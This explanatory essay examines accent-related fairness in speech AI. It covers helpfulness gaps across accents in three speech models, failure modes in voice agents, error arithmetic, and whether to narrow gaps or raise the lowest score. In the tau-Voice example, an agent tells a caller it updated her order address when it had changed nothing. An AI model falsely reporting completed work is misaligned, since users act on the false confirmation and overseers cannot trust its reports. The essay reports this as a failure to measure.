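A system can recognise every word and still give one person a less useful answer than another. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues tested for this with 40 everyday questions, each in two versions, one fluent and one with hesitations. They cloned a male and a female voice for each of six accents, which gave 960 recordings. Three speech language models (LFM2-Audio, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni) answered every recording, producing 2,880 interactions.

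An LLM judge first rated the helpfulness of every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing the speaker's accent. When the researchers pooled the ratings for the three models, they found no significant effect of accent (p = 0.33). Many answers got a 3, so the scale may have been too coarse to pick up small differences.

The judge then compared answers to the same question in pairs. Answers to the Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192, with the rest tied (p = 0.007). This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. The researchers seem to have tested this accent because it had the lowest win rate of the six, and correcting for that choice raises the p-value to about 0.04. The same answers also appear in several comparisons, so the results aren't independent.

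People saw a clearer difference. Eighteen participants read sets of four answers, again without knowing the accents, and picked the most and least helpful. The researchers used 420 of these choices to estimate how often each accent's answer would rank first if all six were shown. If there were no differences between accents, each would rank first 16.7% of the time.

| Accent of the question | Estimated share of first places |
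|---|---|
| Indian | 24.9% |
| American | 20.2% |
| Latin American | 15.7% |
| Southern British | 15.2% |
| Chinese | 12.6% |
| Eastern European | 11.4% |

Answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices were significantly less helpful than answers to American voices. In this statistical model, an answer to an American voice would be more helpful than one to an Eastern European voice about 64% of the time, and more helpful than one to a Chinese voice about 62% of the time. Answers to Indian voices ranked first and those to Southern British voices ranked fourth, so the order doesn't simply split native from foreign accents.

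Poor transcription can't easily explain the result for two of the models. OmniVinci's word error rate (WER) was between 5.8 and 9.1% for every accent, and Qwen3-Omni's was between 5.8 and 8.4%. Both made the fewest errors on the Eastern European voices, so if only transcription had been tested, the models would have seemed to serve these speakers best.

LFM2-Audio sometimes answered a question when the researchers had asked for a transcript, so its WER, which ranged from 15.1 to 116.2%, is a poor measure of how well it recognised speech. It also had the widest gap in helpfulness, 0.59 points between the Southern British and Eastern European voices, compared with a spread of 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni. The human results combine all three models, so some of the difference people saw may still come from LFM2-Audio mishearing the question.

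The weaker answers were seldom rude. The judge rated 88% of comparisons for respectfulness as ties. Answers with a helpfulness rating of 1 or 2 were mostly vague, and about half as long as those rated 4 or 5 (a median of 269 characters against 517). Someone who asks how to prepare for a job interview might hear "do your research and be confident", while someone else gets likely questions and advice on answering them. SD-QA can't reveal this difference because it asks factual questions, such as the population of Dallas, and the answers are either right or wrong.

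The models responded differently to accents even when they could not name them. When the researchers asked them to identify the accent in 180 recordings, they answered "American" 171 times. A developer therefore can't rule out unequal treatment by showing that a model fails to identify accents.

The study's main weakness is that it uses only one man's and one woman's voice for each accent. The Eastern European woman's cloned voice had the lowest average rating, 3.15, while the Eastern European man's average was 0.38 higher. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of accent and gender from those of the individual speaker or flaws in the cloning. Other Eastern European women might therefore get better or worse answers.

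The model mattered more than the accent. Of the 879 answers rated 1 or 2, OmniVinci gave 568, LFM2-Audio 307 and Qwen3-Omni only four. An Eastern European speaker would gain far more by switching from OmniVinci to Qwen3-Omni than by getting the answers OmniVinci gives to Americans.

### Failures that the caller doesn't notice

One call in τ-Voice shows that a customer can hang up satisfied after the agent has failed. The simulated caller had a Sichuan accent and was speaking over noise from a busy street. She wanted to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her house number from 443 to 445. Google's agent first looked her up under an email address she had never given, then asked her to spell her name, found her account and corrected the address in her profile.

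She also asked it to correct the address on her orders. The agent told her that it had updated one of them, but it had not changed any. It never exchanged the jigsaw either. When the agent asked if she needed anything else, the caller replied, "No, that's all. Thanks." The agent had made one of the four changes required in the database.

The accent may have had nothing to do with this, since Google's agent did almost as well with accents as without. The benchmark records only that the task failed, so it doesn't distinguish this mistake from a call where the agent apologised and transferred her to a person. In real life, she would discover the mistake when the parcel went to the wrong house. Haq and colleagues make the same distinction for banking, where a customer can retry after a visible failure but may act on a wrong total.

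Two groups can have the same first-attempt accuracy, and so no accent gap on that measure, but very different kinds of failure. Suppose an assistant correctly answers 75 of 100 questions from each group, Australians and Nigerians, at the first attempt. It asks the Australians to repeat 20 questions and answers five wrongly, while it asks the Nigerians to repeat four and answers 21 wrongly. If half of the repeats succeed, the Australians end up with 85 right answers and five wrong ones, and the Nigerians with 77 right and 21 wrong.

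A person who has to say everything twice may also get worse service, even if they finish every task. Asking them to repeat themselves helps less when the problem is an unusual name or a consistent feature of their pronunciation, because the second attempt will sound much like the first. In τ-Voice, agents often failed to get a name or email address right even after the caller had spelled it letter by letter. The agents then couldn't confirm the caller's identity, which blocked everything else the caller wanted.

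Bogavelli and colleagues score some of this separately as "experience," which includes whether the agent repeats itself or forgets what the caller has told it, keeps its replies short enough to follow by ear, and speaks at the right time. They also found that many cascades failed to respond to short replies or spelled-out words. Even with clean audio, none of the 12 systems had pass rates above 50% for both accuracy and experience.

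A benchmark could report these measures by accent, in the same way as accuracy. It would need to count repeats, calls that customers abandon, transfers to a person, and wrong answers that the system presents as correct.

### Ten questions a day

A five-point accuracy gap adds up to about 180 more wrong answers a year for someone who asks an assistant ten questions a day. If the assistant is right 80% of the time for one speaker and 75% for another, the first gets two wrong answers a day on average and the second gets two and a half.

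The same gap is more noticeable with a better system. At 95% and 90%, the two people get one wrong answer every two days and one every day. If errors occur independently, the first person has about 18 days a month without any wrong answer, and the second has 10 or 11. At 80% and 75%, days without an error are rare for both people, so the difference is harder to notice:

| Accuracy | Wrong answers per day | Days without an error, out of 30 |
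|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.5 | 18 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 10.5 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The total number of errors also matters to a company. If a million people in the group the system serves less well each ask ten questions a day, a five-point accuracy gap means 500,000 more wrong answers daily.

Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors are spread across a group. The drop from 80% to 75% could mean half an extra error a day for everyone. It could also mean that accuracy stays at 80% for four people in five and falls to 55% for the fifth, who would probably give up on the assistant. Faisal and colleagues treat each question as a separate interaction, so their fairness score is the same in both cases.

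Everyday speech and local questions can make real gaps larger or smaller than the benchmark's. People learn to avoid requests that have failed before. When someone stops asking for songs by a certain artist, those requests no longer produce errors, and a company that looks only at its usage records could mistake the drop in errors for an improvement.

### Should a developer narrow the gap or raise the lowest score?

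Faisal and colleagues support narrowing gaps by citing a "least difference principle", which they attribute to the philosopher John Rawls. They illustrate their view with three systems and two language varieties, A and B. With invented numbers, the first system might score 80 for A and 60 for B, the second 70 for both, and the third 80 for both. They consider the third ideal and prefer the second to the first, although they note that the second achieves equality at the expense of A.

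The objection is that a developer can reach equality without helping anyone. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. A fourth system that scores 60 for both varieties also has no gap, but compared with the first system, speakers of A have lost 20 points and speakers of B have gained nothing. Judged by the gap alone, the fourth system is as good as the ideal one.

Rawls's own principle, the difference principle, avoids this. *A Theory of Justice* accepts inequalities if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. By that standard, 70 for both is better than 80 for A and 60 for B, because speakers of B gain ten points. Lowering A's score to 60 would not be an improvement. A system that scored 90 for A and 65 for B would also be better than one that scored 80 and 60, although its gap is wider.

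In τ-Voice, the fairer agent depends on whether fairness means a small accent gap or a high success rate for callers with accents. Google's agent had the smaller gap, at one point against 11 for OpenAI's, but callers with accents completed 60% of their tasks with OpenAI's agent and 44% with Google's. Someone with a Bengali accent who wants to return a jacket would have good reason to choose OpenAI's agent.

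Developers face the same choice when they change a system. Bao's more elaborate search system gave better answers to both the American and the Nigerian voice, but widened the gap between them from 6 points to 10. The training that narrowed Gemma's dialect gap lowered its scores on both standard and dialect English. Someone who cares about the worst-off would choose the first change and reject the second, while someone trying to minimize the gap would do the opposite. The entropy index doesn't resolve this, because it also measures how unequal the benefits are relative to their average.

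The gap still matters when people compete with one another. If an employer compares transcripts of job interviews, an applicant whose transcript has more errors is at a disadvantage, even if the software has improved for everyone. A gap can also be a sign that a developer has left an avoidable problem unsolved. If a system works well for one group, it can do the task, so more varied training data may fix the remaining errors for another group.

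Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society, not single products, so applying his principle to a voice assistant is an analogy. The speakers with the lowest scores may also not be the least advantaged in other respects. A well-paid lawyer with a strong Scottish accent may get worse transcripts than a poor teenager with a standard one, but may also have a human assistant to make phone calls for them.

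A critic who calls a speech system unfair can use benchmark scores as evidence, and should report the lowest score for any accent alongside the gap between accents. The critic also has to defend the standard of fairness they are using and show how the errors harm people. If a rival product works much better for the same speakers at a similar price, that is evidence that the developer could have avoided the problem.

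### What an SD-QA score supports

A developer who quotes an SD-QA score should state which speakers it was measured on. For example, the single score in VoiceBench's ranking covers only American recordings. The table shows what different results would justify.

| Result | A fair claim | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The SD-QA score in VoiceBench's ranking | The system scored 84 on short factual questions that a few speakers from the south-eastern United States read aloud | It handles accents well |
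| Scores for all eleven English varieties | It scored between 72 and 81 on the same questions from eleven places, with about five speakers for each | It works equally well for Nigerians and Australians |
| A significantly smaller gap than a rival's on the same recordings | It narrows the gap for these speakers | It is fair |
| Written and spoken scores for each variety | It loses four points when the Australians ask aloud and nine when the Nigerians do | It gives Nigerians worse service |

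The last claim could be true, but we would need evidence of what happened to people after they got wrong answers to show it. SD-QA doesn't include second attempts, requests for advice or tasks to complete.

A buyer can use SD-QA to compare products cheaply and drop those that do badly on the relevant accents. The buyer should then test the remaining products on its own tasks with its own customers. A bank in Nairobi, for example, could ask 50 customers with different first languages to check a balance, dispute a payment and block a card, using the names of local shops. Staff would record whether each customer succeeded, how many times they had to repeat themselves, and whether the assistant reported success when it had failed.

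The bank's test should include people who have stopped using its current phone system, because they may be the ones whose speech it recognizes least accurately. It should also measure how quickly a customer can reach a person. If 46 of the 50 customers blocked their card without help, two had to ask for a person, and two wrongly believed their card was blocked, the bank could publish those figures. It would also have to fix the false confirmations before launch, whatever the assistant scored on SD-QA.
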